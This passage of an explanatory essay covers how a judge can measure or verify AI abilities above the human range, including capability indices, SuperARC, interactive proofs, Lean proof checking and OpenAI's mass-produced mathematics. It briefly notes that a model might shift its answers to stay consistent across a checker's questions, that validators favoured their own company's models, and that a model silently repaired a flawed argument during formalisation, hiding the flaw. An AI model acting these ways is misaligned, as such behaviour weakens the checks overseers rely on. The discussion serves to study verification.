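Speed contests can have even more room above the human range. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, one of which was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. A judge can time a record without understanding how it was achieved, and a later system can beat it. The contest has no pass mark at which it ends, although there must be a physical limit to the speed.

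### Joining many tests into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the idea of intermediate opponents to tests. Epoch AI assigns each system a capability and each test a difficulty and a steepness, choosing the values that best reproduce all the published scores. A system and a test it has never taken can still be placed on the same scale, because other systems' scores connect them.

Suppose an old system gets half the questions right on an old test and none on a new one, while a strong system gets all of them right on the old test and half on the new one. Those scores put no upper limit on the distance between the two systems. Then a third system gets 90 per cent on the old test and 10 per cent on the new one. If scores on both tests rise with ability as steeply as in Rasch's model, the third system is 2.2 units above the old system and 2.2 below the strong one, so the distance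 between the old and strong systems is 4.4 units.

Epoch set the scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. GPT-4 then scores about 126 and GPT-6 Astra 167. This lets a judge compare the two steps: the one from GPT-5 to Astra is about two-thirds as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, even though the tests that separated the earlier pair may be useless for the later pair. The index has no upper limit as long as people keep adding tests that the best systems sometimes fail.

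The index can also be used to measure changes in the speed of progress. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog summary of METR's report on Anthropic in November, the company's progress on the index since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as before (interval 1.3 to 3 times). This comparison assumes that a point near 165 represents as much progress as a point near 135. In the model behind the index, both points have the same effect on the odds of success, but they may not be equally hard to achieve or equally useful in practice.

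### What a number above the human range means

A judge can predict that a chess program rated 3,600 will score about 10 points in 11 games against one rated 3,200, and can then check the prediction, without understanding either program's moves. The ratings are useful because they summarise past results and can be used to predict new ones.

Only differences between ratings are meaningful, because the scale has no natural zero. The program's rating is 25 per cent higher than a human's 2,880, but this doesn't make the program 25 per cent better. Adding 1,000 to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged but reduce that lead to 19 per cent. The Epoch index has no natural zero either, so Astra's score of 167 doesn't make it 11 per cent more capable than GPT-5. Epoch builds the index from the scores of AI systems, so the index compares them with one another and has no fixed point for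 the ability of a human expert.

A score also applies only to the kind of work it was measured on. METR's tasks are self-contained, and software can check the answers. METR says that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from OpenAI and Google about their own work, that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart and the Epoch index greatly overestimate the length of research task that AI can handle in practice. Real projects are messier than test items, so both kinds of figure could be accurate for the work they describe.

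### One scale or many

All these scales assume that one number can describe a candidate. In Rasch's model, a question that is harder than another for one candidate has to be harder for every candidate. This may be roughly true of schoolchildren who followed the same syllabus, but different questions may be hard for a machine.

Suppose a scale based on people gives reading a cluttered clock face a difficulty of −2 and solving an advanced integral a difficulty of 3. A machine reads 40 per cent of the clocks correctly and solves 95 per cent of the integrals. Its estimated ability is −2.4 based on the clocks and 5.9 based on the integrals. An average of the two would describe neither result, and it would change if the examiner added more clocks.

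Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this kind of profile strange intelligence, a mix of superhuman and subhuman abilities that rarely occurs in people. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of a savant system, which far exceeds humans at some tasks and falls well below them at others. Schneider's warning applies to recognising superintelligence, because a judge who expects a machine to become fully humanlike first may never see that stage. The machine could already have passed people in most fields while it still struggled with clocks.

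They also note that language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but that a machine with a high score may lack the wider abilities that such a score might suggest in a person.

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) also argues that researchers should develop and validate tests for AI systems instead of reading human traits into scores on human tests. Psychologists calibrate a test on a human population and collect evidence that its scores reflect the intended trait in that population. Researchers can't assume that this evidence carries over to a machine. For example, a person who can repeat a long list of digits backwards probably has a good working memory, which also helps with reasoning, but a simple program can reverse a million digits without being able to reason at all.

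This objection applies most strongly to claims about intelligence in general. If a machine solves a fair sample of integrals, that is good evidence that it can solve integrals, even if the examiners wrote them for humans. A judge needs the test's calibration on humans only to infer a broader ability from the result, such as general intelligence.

An AI system's ability can vary widely within one job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents succeed on their own in 79 per cent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involve launching them and 25 per cent of those that involve writing the code that runs finished models. Differences in task length may explain some of this variation, but METR found a similar split among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about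 a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon, the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, was around 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chance of success on most of these tasks was far from a half.

The November update extended the comparison to work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People have to decide what counts as a good answer on these tasks, so the result might partly reflect the staff's own taste. Even so, it would be strange to describe these systems simply as having a horizon of a week.

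Even Elo ratings can fail above the human range. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, which plays Go better than any human. The new programs won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo, yet human amateurs could beat them. No set of three ratings can put KataGo above the amateurs, the amateurs above the new programs and the new programs above KataGo.

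AI systems that do well on one difficult test usually do well on others, so a single scale is still a reasonable summary of how they compare. The Epoch index would predict scores badly if this weren't so. But most of the systems behind the index are language models with similar designs and training data, which may be why their abilities rise together. A different kind of system might not fit the pattern. A judge who wants to know whether a system exceeds humans "in virtually all domains", as Bostrom's definition requires, has to look at the domains separately.

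### Universal intelligence

Some researchers have tried to define a scale without using humans at all. The best known attempt is the Legg-Hutter score, which the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all environments μ that a computer program could generate. An environment here is any task that gives the agent observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment.

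The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives more weight to simpler environments. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, while one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. The definition applies to a bacterium, a person or a superintelligence, and humans have no special place on the scale.

Nobody can calculate the score, because a judge would need infinitely many environments and the value of K for each one. Finding a short program for an environment shows that K is at most that program's length. To prove that no shorter one exists, the judge would have to know what every shorter program does, including any that are still running and may never stop. Turing showed that no general method can decide which programs stop, and K is uncomputable for a closely related reason.

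The score also depends on the reference machine, in effect the programming language in which the judge measures program length. Suppose one language describes a maze in 10 bits and a card game in 15, and another language reverses these lengths. If agent A is excellent at mazes and poor at cards, and agent B is the opposite, A scores higher on these two tasks under the first language and B scores higher under the second. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program. This hardly matters for very long programs, but 20 extra bits change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

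Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this dependence makes Legg-Hutter intelligence entirely subjective. Hutter had helped to propose the measure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint about arbitrary weights applies here too, because although the formula removes human tasks from the definition, somebody still has to choose the language.

### SuperARC

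*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, Nature Communications, June 2026) tries to turn similar ideas into a test researchers can run. It is based on the view that understanding something means finding a short description of it that also predicts what comes next. Newton's laws, for example, briefly describe a huge number of observations of planets and also predict where the planets will be next year.

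The researchers gave AI systems several tasks with sequences of digits. In one, models specialised in time series had to predict the last digit of a binary sequence. On sequences with a hidden rule, the best of them, Lag-Llama, was right 70 per cent of the time, while two others barely reached 50 per cent. On random sequences, all of them did about as well as guessing. In other tasks, language models had to write formulas or programs that reproduced a sequence, and they did worse as the sequences became more complex.

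The main score comes from 100 short binary sequences. For each one, a model has to give a formula that reproduces it exactly. A correct answer can simply print the digits, list the positions of the ones, or do neither and use some other rule. If ρ₁ is the share of answers that use another rule, ρ₂ the share that list positions and ρ₃ the share that print the digits, the score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100.

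Each δ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much simpler the formulas are than the sequences, so a model that prints every sequence correctly gets less than 0.01. Wrong answers score nothing.

The researchers measure simplicity with two linked methods. The first runs a vast number of very small programs and records how often each short sequence comes out, on the principle that simple sequences appear more often. The second cuts a longer sequence into blocks, sums the values for the distinct blocks and adds a small amount for repeats. Together the methods also supply a program for each sequence, so the researchers can treat them as a candidate as well as a way to measure simplicity.

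This reference method scores 1.000. The best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.042, entirely by listing positions. Several older models printed every sequence and scored 0.007 or 0.008. Fifteen of the 28 language models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.000 because all their answers were wrong. The researchers conclude that language models are far from superintelligence and that newer versions are often worse at this kind of reasoning than older ones.

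The scores of zero are hard to accept as measures of ability. Printing the digits counts as a correct answer, and a model that can write working software can surely copy a short row of ones and zeros. GPT-5.2 may have tried to find a cleverer rule and failed, or misunderstood what the researchers wanted. Either way, its score is weak evidence about the limit of its ability, and doesn't distinguish it from the other 14 models at the bottom.

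The perfect score is just as uninformative. The paper says that the reference method excels "by design" and "would achieve" full marks. The same method is used to measure how simple a sequence is and to produce the winning answer, so its score of 1.000 mainly shows that its answers are best by its own measure. The choice of reference machine also matters most for short sequences. A tiny program in the method's own catalogue might generate a row of 12 digits, while in an ordinary programming language the shortest program could be one that simply prints the row.

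The researchers left whole-number sequences out of the main score because language models did much better on them. They think the models remembered famous sequences from their training data. That is plausible, but recognising a sequence and knowing its rule is also useful. The decision also removed the questions on which the models had done best.

The results are also getting old. The newest models in the table came out in late 2025, and Mowshowitz's *AI #196* was discussing OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 in November 2026. When King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) announced the first version of the work, the psychologist Gary Marcus took the results as support for his view that language models are not moving towards real intelligence. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), an interview with the senior researcher,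 Hector Zenil, begins with an amateur who had recently used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old mathematical problem, so a system can evidently score close to zero on this scale and still help with difficult research.

The deepest disagreement is over the definition of superintelligence. The paper calls optimal prediction the "natural assumption" for superintelligence, and Zenil told Nautilus that a superintelligent system would have to be "superhuman and flawless". Bostrom's definition does not require perfection. A system that outdid every human scientist, engineer and novelist would meet it even if the system sometimes missed a pattern in a row of digits, but that lapse would fail Zenil's test.

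The reference method gets the top score, and the paper presents it as an example of superintelligence, although it cannot hold a conversation or plan an experiment. The researchers accept that a system could excel at SuperARC while lacking common sense, social intelligence and goal-directed behaviour. They also don't expect people to do especially well on such tasks, and their table gives no human score. A score of 0.5 would show that a candidate was good at finding short rules for binary sequences, but not whether it was above the human range even at that task.

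## Tests a judge can set without knowing the answer

Many exams require an examiner who knows the answers, so they cannot measure much beyond what the examiner knows. But a teacher who doesn't know the factors of 8,051 can ask for them and check a pupil's answer with one multiplication. A task is checkable if a judge can verify its answers without being able to find them. Every checkable task is a counterexample to premise 2 of the only-an-equal argument, the claim that telling good answers from bad requires being able to produce good ones.

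### Hard to find, easy to check

In 1876 the French mathematician Édouard Lucas showed that 2^67 − 1, a number with 21 digits, is not prime, but his method didn't reveal its factors. The American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented the factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287, at a meeting in 1903. According to a well-known story, he worked out 2^67 − 1 on one side of the blackboard, multiplied the two factors on the other, and sat down without speaking. He reportedly said later that the search had taken three years of Sundays. His audience could check the result in a few minutes without knowing how he had found it.

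Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of yes-or-no questions where, whenever the answer is yes, there is evidence for it that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

For example, a candidate might claim that three colours are enough to colour a map of 100 regions so that no two neighbours match. A judge cannot try all 3^100 (about 5 × 10^47) ways to colour the map. But if the candidate supplies a coloured map, the judge only has to compare each pair of neighbours, and a map of this size has at most 294 pairs. If the candidate claims that three colours are not enough, the judge is in a worse position, because nobody knows a kind of short proof that would work for every such map.

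The questions that a computer can answer quickly without help form a smaller class, P, unless the two classes turn out to be the same. If they were the same, finding an answer to any of these questions would never be vastly harder than checking one. Most computer scientists believe that the classes differ because decades of attempts to find fast methods have failed, but no one has proved it.

Such beliefs can be wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how long any method must take to solve a certain kind of logical puzzle. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи* reports that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, will lead the checking with Ryan Williams. Even if the disproof is correct, P and NP may still differ. To test a candidate this year, a judge needs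 only a task that is currently too hard for the judge.

### Questions with a hidden answer

A judge can also start with the answer and construct the question from it. For example, the judge can pick two 150-digit prime numbers and multiply them. An ordinary laptop can do this in seconds, because there are fast ways to test whether a number is prime. Recovering the primes from the product is far harder. In 2020, researchers factored a 250-digit number of this type. The computation, spread across many machines, took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core.

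A judge who multiplies two large primes and asks for the factors has set a planted problem. The judge knows the primes but could not have worked them out from the product, which is what the test requires. That answers an objection that may come from those who think only an equal can judge an ability, namely that the judge produced the answer.

Planted problems have to be hard to solve without the hidden answer, which is difficult to guarantee. A judge could colour 100 points at random and draw lines only between points of different colours, so that a valid colouring must exist. But with enough lines, a fairly simple program can recover the colouring from the pattern. The ability under test may also be very narrow. A machine with a fast method of factoring would pass every factoring test but might be able to do nothing else.

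Mathematicians used a similar idea for First Proof, a set of ten research problems they had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten. Each answer had to be a whole proof, and a correct proof may look nothing like the examiner's own, so experts still had to read the submissions. Prime factors are easier to mark because every number has only one set.

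### The colour-blind judge

Suppose a judge cannot tell red from green and holds two balls that look identical. The candidate claims that one is red and the other green. The judge can test this claim without ever seeing the difference:

1. The judge shows the candidate one ball in each hand.
2. The judge puts both hands out of sight and secretly tosses a coin. On heads the judge swaps the balls, and on tails the judge leaves them where they are.
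3. The judge shows the balls again and asks whether they have changed hands.

If the balls are the same colour, nothing the candidate sees depends on the coin. The candidate can only guess, and will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly in 20 rounds is

(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576,

which is below one in a million. A candidate who can see the colours will get all 20 right.

The judge can tolerate a few slips. Someone who guesses has about one chance in 5,000 of getting at least 18 rounds right, so a candidate who scores that well probably sees a difference too. But the judge has to consider how many candidates have tried. If a million people guess their way through the test, about one of them will get a perfect score.

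Each round is a planted problem, because the judge knows whether the balls changed hands. The result of the coin toss has to stay secret, and the balls must not differ in any way other than colour. If one has a scratch, a colour-blind candidate could pass by watching the scratch, and the judge would have learned only that the balls differ somehow.

### Interactive proofs

The same method works on a mathematical question about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Graphs with 20 points have about 2.4 × 10^18 relabellings, but a candidate who says that two graphs are isomorphic can give the judge the right one, which the judge can check against each line in the graphs. Nobody knows a form of short written evidence that would always show that two graphs are not isomorphic.

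In the 1980s the computer scientists Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way for a judge to test a candidate's claim that two graphs are not isomorphic. The judge secretly picks one of the graphs, scrambles its labels at random and asks the candidate which graph it came from. If the graphs are different, a capable candidate can always tell. If they are isomorphic, the scrambled copy could equally well have come from either, so the candidate can only guess. After 20 correct answers the judge can be confident that the graphs differ.

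Computer scientists call this an interactive proof, because the judge asks questions instead of reading a finished argument. Another interactive proof lets a judge check a total that would take far too long to add up. Suppose the candidate claims that the values of 2*xy* + *x* + 3*y* add up to 10 when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. This example has only four values, but the method also works for long formulas:

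1. The candidate adds up the two values of *y* and sends the result, 4*x* + 3. The judge tries *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, gets 3 and 7, and confirms that they add up to 10.
2. The judge picks a random number for *x*, such as 5. The expression 4*x* + 3 is then 23, so the candidate now has to justify 23.
3. The candidate puts *x* = 5 into the original formula and sends 13*y* + 5. The judge tries *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, gets 5 and 18, and confirms that they add up to 23.
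4. The judge picks a random *y*, such as 7, for which 13*y* + 5 is 96. The judge then puts *x* = 5 and *y* = 7 into the original formula and also gets 96.

A candidate who falsely claimed a total of 11 would have to send a false expression in step 1, such as 5*x* + 3. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the judge picks *x* from a billion numbers, the false expression will almost certainly give the wrong value. The candidate then has to defend another false total, and the judge's own calculation in the last step shows that it is false. With 100 variables there would be about 10^30 values to add up, but the judge would need only 100 rounds. If no variable is squared, the chance that a false total passes every round is at most one in ten million.

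In 1990 Adi Shamir used this method to prove the theorem IP = PSPACE, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. IP is the class of questions on which an all-powerful candidate can convince a judge who has limited time and can toss coins. The theorem says that this class is the same as PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can settle with limited memory, however long it takes. One such question is who wins from a given position in the board game Hex when both sides play perfectly. In principle, then, a strong enough candidate could convince a judge who plays Hex badly that Black can force a win on an enormous board.

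The theorem has demanding conditions. Somebody must state the question exactly, and nobody has turned "Would this city be fairer without inheritance?" into a formula. The judge must keep its random choices secret until the time comes to reveal them. The candidate may also need far more ability to prove the answer than to know it. A superhuman Hex player could be right about who wins but unable to do the algebra for the proof, so failing to convince the judge is weak evidence against the candidate. Proposals for AI systems to debate in front of a weaker judge grew out of the same theory.

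### Program checkers

In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan applied similar ideas to ordinary software. Their program checkers test whether a program's answer on one input is right by running the program on other inputs. If the program is correct on every input, the checker accepts the answer. If the answer is wrong, the checker very probably rejects it, even if the program is correct on every other input.

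A test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 shows how much less work it can take to check an answer than to compute it. Suppose a program claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives the table *C*. If each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, computing *C* by the school method takes a billion multiplications. The judge can instead make a random list *r* of 1,000 zeros and ones and compare *A* × (*B* × *r*) with *C* × *r*, which takes about three million. If *C* is wrong, the two results will differ at least half the time. If the judge repeats the test with 20 separate random lists, a wrong table has less than one chance in a million of passing every time.

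A checker that asks further questions relies on the program answering each question independently of the ones before it. An AI system that remembers the conversation might change its answers to make them consistent, so the judge would have to put each question to a fresh copy. A checker also certifies only one answer at a time, so the next one could still be wrong.

### Unsolved questions without a formal test

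Most questions people want answered have no quick mathematical check. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to use such questions as a test. They started with about three million unanswered questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and selected 500 that seemed clear, difficult and worth answering. The subjects ranged from mathematics to history and science fiction. Because there was no answer key, they built validators, AI systems that try to rule out proposed answers.

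The strictest validator used two language models. Each model worked out which question an answer seemed to address, looked for errors of fact or logic, and then judged whether the answer was correct. Each model repeated every check three times, and an answer passed only if every verdict was favourable.

The researchers tested the validators on 500 answers to questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, which has an answer key. The strictest validator was right 85.4 per cent of the time, but the published figures imply that only 65 of the answers were correct, so rejecting every answer would have been right 87 per cent of the time. The strictest validator passed 40 answers, of which 16 were correct, and rejected the other 49 correct ones. An answer that passed therefore had a 40 per cent chance of being correct, compared with 13 per cent for all 500. These figures are approximate because the exam's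 answer key contains many errors.

Making the validators stricter did not reliably help. When the researchers increased the repetitions for one model from three to five, it passed fewer correct answers, and a larger share of the answers it passed were wrong. Simple validators also overrated answers from their own model and from others by the same company. When six validators ranked the candidates, four models came first at least once.

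At least one answer passed the validator for 144 of the 500 unsolved questions. People checked the answers to 91 of these questions and found correct ones for only 10. The true share may be somewhat higher, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right, so the reviewers probably got through more of the wrong ones. A common fault was an invented reference that the validator had not detected. The models are now old, but the experiment shows why a validator without an answer key is more useful for narrowing down a set of answers than for ranking candidates.

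### Proof assistants

In mathematics a judge can do much better by using a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written as computer code. AI companies mostly use one called Lean. A small part of it, the kernel, confirms that every step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. Checking a proof this way requires no understanding of why it works, and the kernel could not have found most of the proofs it accepts. Lean is therefore a counterexample to premise 2 from within mathematics, unlike the example of the diner judging a meal.

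The kernel checks the statement in the code, which may not be the one people had in mind. For example, Lean defines subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) so that the result never goes below zero, which makes 3 − 5 equal to 0. A careless user could then prove that subtracting 5 from some number smaller than 5 gives 0. The proof would be valid, but the statement would not mean what most readers would expect. A theorem about numbers that are both odd and even would also be easy to prove, since no such numbers exist.

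The kernel could also contain a bug. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions one that briefly let a false disproof of a famous conjecture pass in the summer of 2026. A judge can run a proof through more than one version of the kernel, because programmers have written versions in several languages and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

### Open problems as a test

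A test can include problems that nobody has solved if there is a way to check the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems, each with a program written to check any proposed solution. In one, the candidate must find a curve with a rare property. Nobody knew of such a curve when the problem was set, but the program can test whether a candidate's equation produces one.

FrontierMath Erdős uses Lean for problems that need a proof. Paul Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who posed many hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues them. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom chose 68 of the 652 still open in August 2026, looking for important, hard ones. This matters because some Erdős problems had stayed open mainly for lack of attention, and solving one of those would show little about a candidate's ability.

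Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. It found a counterexample to one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Astra solved three more in less systematic attempts with larger budgets, but all its attempts together cost over $220,000.

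A solved problem is strong evidence, because no textbook contained the answer and the examiners didn't know it. The 66 failures are harder to interpret, since a candidate has to find a proof and write all of it in Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved a different Erdős problem, its written proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. Most of that code was needed to derive a known result that the written proof could cite. A candidate with the right idea could therefore run out of money before finishing the Lean proof.

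The formal statements could be wrong too. Fifty came from a collection that Google maintains, and Epoch had AI write the other 18. These had passed Epoch's first review, but Epoch was still looking for more experts to check them. Checking all 68 statements is manageable because they are short and take far less work to read than 68 proofs.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results, which came from about 4,000 problems the company had given the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a complete proof in Lean.

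The number of failed attempts hardly matters for a proof that Lean has accepted, but it matters a great deal for other results. Suppose the model solved 300 of the 4,000 problems, and 5 per cent of its 3,700 failures looked convincing enough to publish. Then 185 of the 485 apparent solutions, or 38 per cent, would be wrong. These numbers are invented, but they show why Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the failures as well.

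Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited its own audit with finding the problem, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

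Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4 per cent, but this counts only the errors people have found, and they have probably not read most of the manuscripts closely. Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in Lean and number theory at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he considered only seven relevant, and just one had a Lean proof. In late November Infobae reported that Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs might contain serious errors.

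Mathematicians also had trouble reading the manuscripts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Baker and Hobson may have felt the same about Ramanujan's letters. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that the mathematician Melissa Lee showed one prominent result to GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker AI system, which labelled it a serious hallucination. That verdict doesn't show whether the result is wrong, since a judge may reject an argument only because it is unfamiliar.

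One striking claim concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the function's important zeros lie on a single line, where a quantity called the real part equals 1/2. The manuscript claims that none has a real part above 7/8, which is much weaker but still went far beyond what anyone had proved. The manuscript is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues point out that the theorem's formal statement takes only nine lines and uses the standard definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics. Somebody outside OpenAI has rerun the Lean check. A judge who wants to know whether the theorem is true can read the nine-line statement and rely on Lean's kernel to check the proof.

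Many of the other results were harder to confirm. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements as a whole matched the original problems. Some proofs also depend on others in the release. One would settle whether any method can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, but it relies on two other new results that nobody had confirmed.

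Lean also cannot show that an idea is new. In August, OpenAI published ten results on problems that it said had seen no progress for at least a decade. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The proofs could still be correct, but they would be weaker evidence of the model's own inventiveness.

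### A correct proof beside a wrong one

A Lean proof can be correct when the written proof that comes with it is not. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof, factoring the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and asserting that neither factor is ever negative. The factorisation is wrong, since at *x* = 0 the expression equals 1 but the product of the factors is −1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn the argument into Lean, it silently used the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could have concluded that the faulty argument was sound.

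They found similar mismatches between OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and the Lean version announced with it in September. At one step, the paper limits the size of a function using four extra derivatives, but the Lean code needs five, so it proves something weaker. At another, the paper and the code use different arguments to reach different bounds. The researchers say the Lean code doesn't guarantee that the paper is right, though they don't claim it is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

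Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully into code is, in general, even harder than Turing's unsolvable problem of deciding which programs stop. Their result is about handling every possible text, including hopelessly ambiguous ones, so a mathematician can still check that nine particular lines mean what they should.

How much these mismatches matter depends on what the judge wants to know. A mathematician who plans to build on a lemma in the paper needs the paper to be right, but a judge who asks only whether the candidate can prove the theorem can ignore the paper, because the code is a proof by itself.

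In November, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read in full. The next day, the organisation that develops Lean said it had "full confidence" in the proof. ASCII.jp's *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か* adds that several people ran the code successfully and several proof checkers accepted it. Two independent tools also confirmed that the statement it proves matches Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis. If the proof is correct, OpenAI's weaker claim about the zeta function is also true. Mathematicians could know that the hypothesis was true before anyone understood why.

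### The abc dispute

Experts without such a checker can disagree for years about whether a proof is right. The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers with no common factor for which *a* + *b* = *c*. It compares *c* with the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. For 3 + 125 = 128, those primes are 2, 3 and 5, so the product is 30, much smaller than 128. The conjecture is that such cases are rare. More exactly, for any power greater than 1, only finitely many of these sums have a *c* larger than the product raised to that power.

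In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected mathematician at Kyoto University, posted a claimed proof of more than 500 pages that used a theory of his own that almost nobody else understood. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two leading number theorists from Germany, spent several days discussing it with him in 2018 and concluded that a crucial step did not follow. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. A Kyoto journal published the proof in 2021. Mochizuki was its chief editor but took no part in the decision. Most specialists elsewhere remained unconvinced.

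All three were experts, and they could point to the same step on the same page, but neither side could persuade the other. The conjecture would have been easy to state in Lean, but they had no proof in a form that a machine could check. Even a Lean proof of the conjecture might not have vindicated Mochizuki, because it could have used a different argument from his.

In December 2020 Scholze asked users of Lean to check a proof of his own, written with Dustin Clausen, because he wasn't entirely sure of it. They finished in July 2022. AI has since made this kind of work much faster. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Harald Helfgott claimed in 2013 to have proved that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. After corrections, his argument took up more than 500 pages, about as many as Mochizuki's. A formal check confirmed it in November 2026.

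### When checking is no easier

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth objects to concluding from examples like these that checking an answer is generally easier than finding one. He points out that people get this idea from problems in NP, which is by definition the class of problems whose answers are easy to check, so these problems can't show that the rule holds in general.

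For some tasks, producing a good answer is easier than checking one. Anyone who has taken a programming course can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Similarly, a careful programmer may be able to write a small program without a security hole but be unable to tell whether someone else's million-line program contains one.

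Whether the objection holds can depend on what the judge asks for. Suppose a candidate has to plan a round trip through 30 towns. If the judge asks for a route shorter than 1,000 kilometres, the judge can check the answer by adding up 30 distances. If the judge asks for the shortest possible route, there are about 4 × 10^30 routes to compare, and although some methods can rule out most of them, nobody knows a quick check that works in every case. A judge can avoid this difficulty and still show that a candidate is better than everyone before it by asking it to beat the best known route.

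| Kind of task | Example | Can a weaker judge check the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Find something that meets a stated condition | Prime factors, a counterexample, a route under 1,000 km | Yes, if the condition is quick to test |
| Recover an answer that the judge has hidden | The primes behind a product | Yes, by comparison |
| Show that two things differ | Two balls, two graphs | Yes, with secret random questions |
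| Prove a theorem | The zeta function result | Yes, if there is a formal proof and the statement is right |
| Find the best answer | The shortest route, the best move in chess | Often not, but the judge can often compare it with a rival |
| Show that nothing is wrong | A large program with no security holes | Often not, unless a proof comes with it |
| Give good advice or a deep idea | Whether to abolish inheritance | Not by these methods, though waiting for the outcome sometimes helps |

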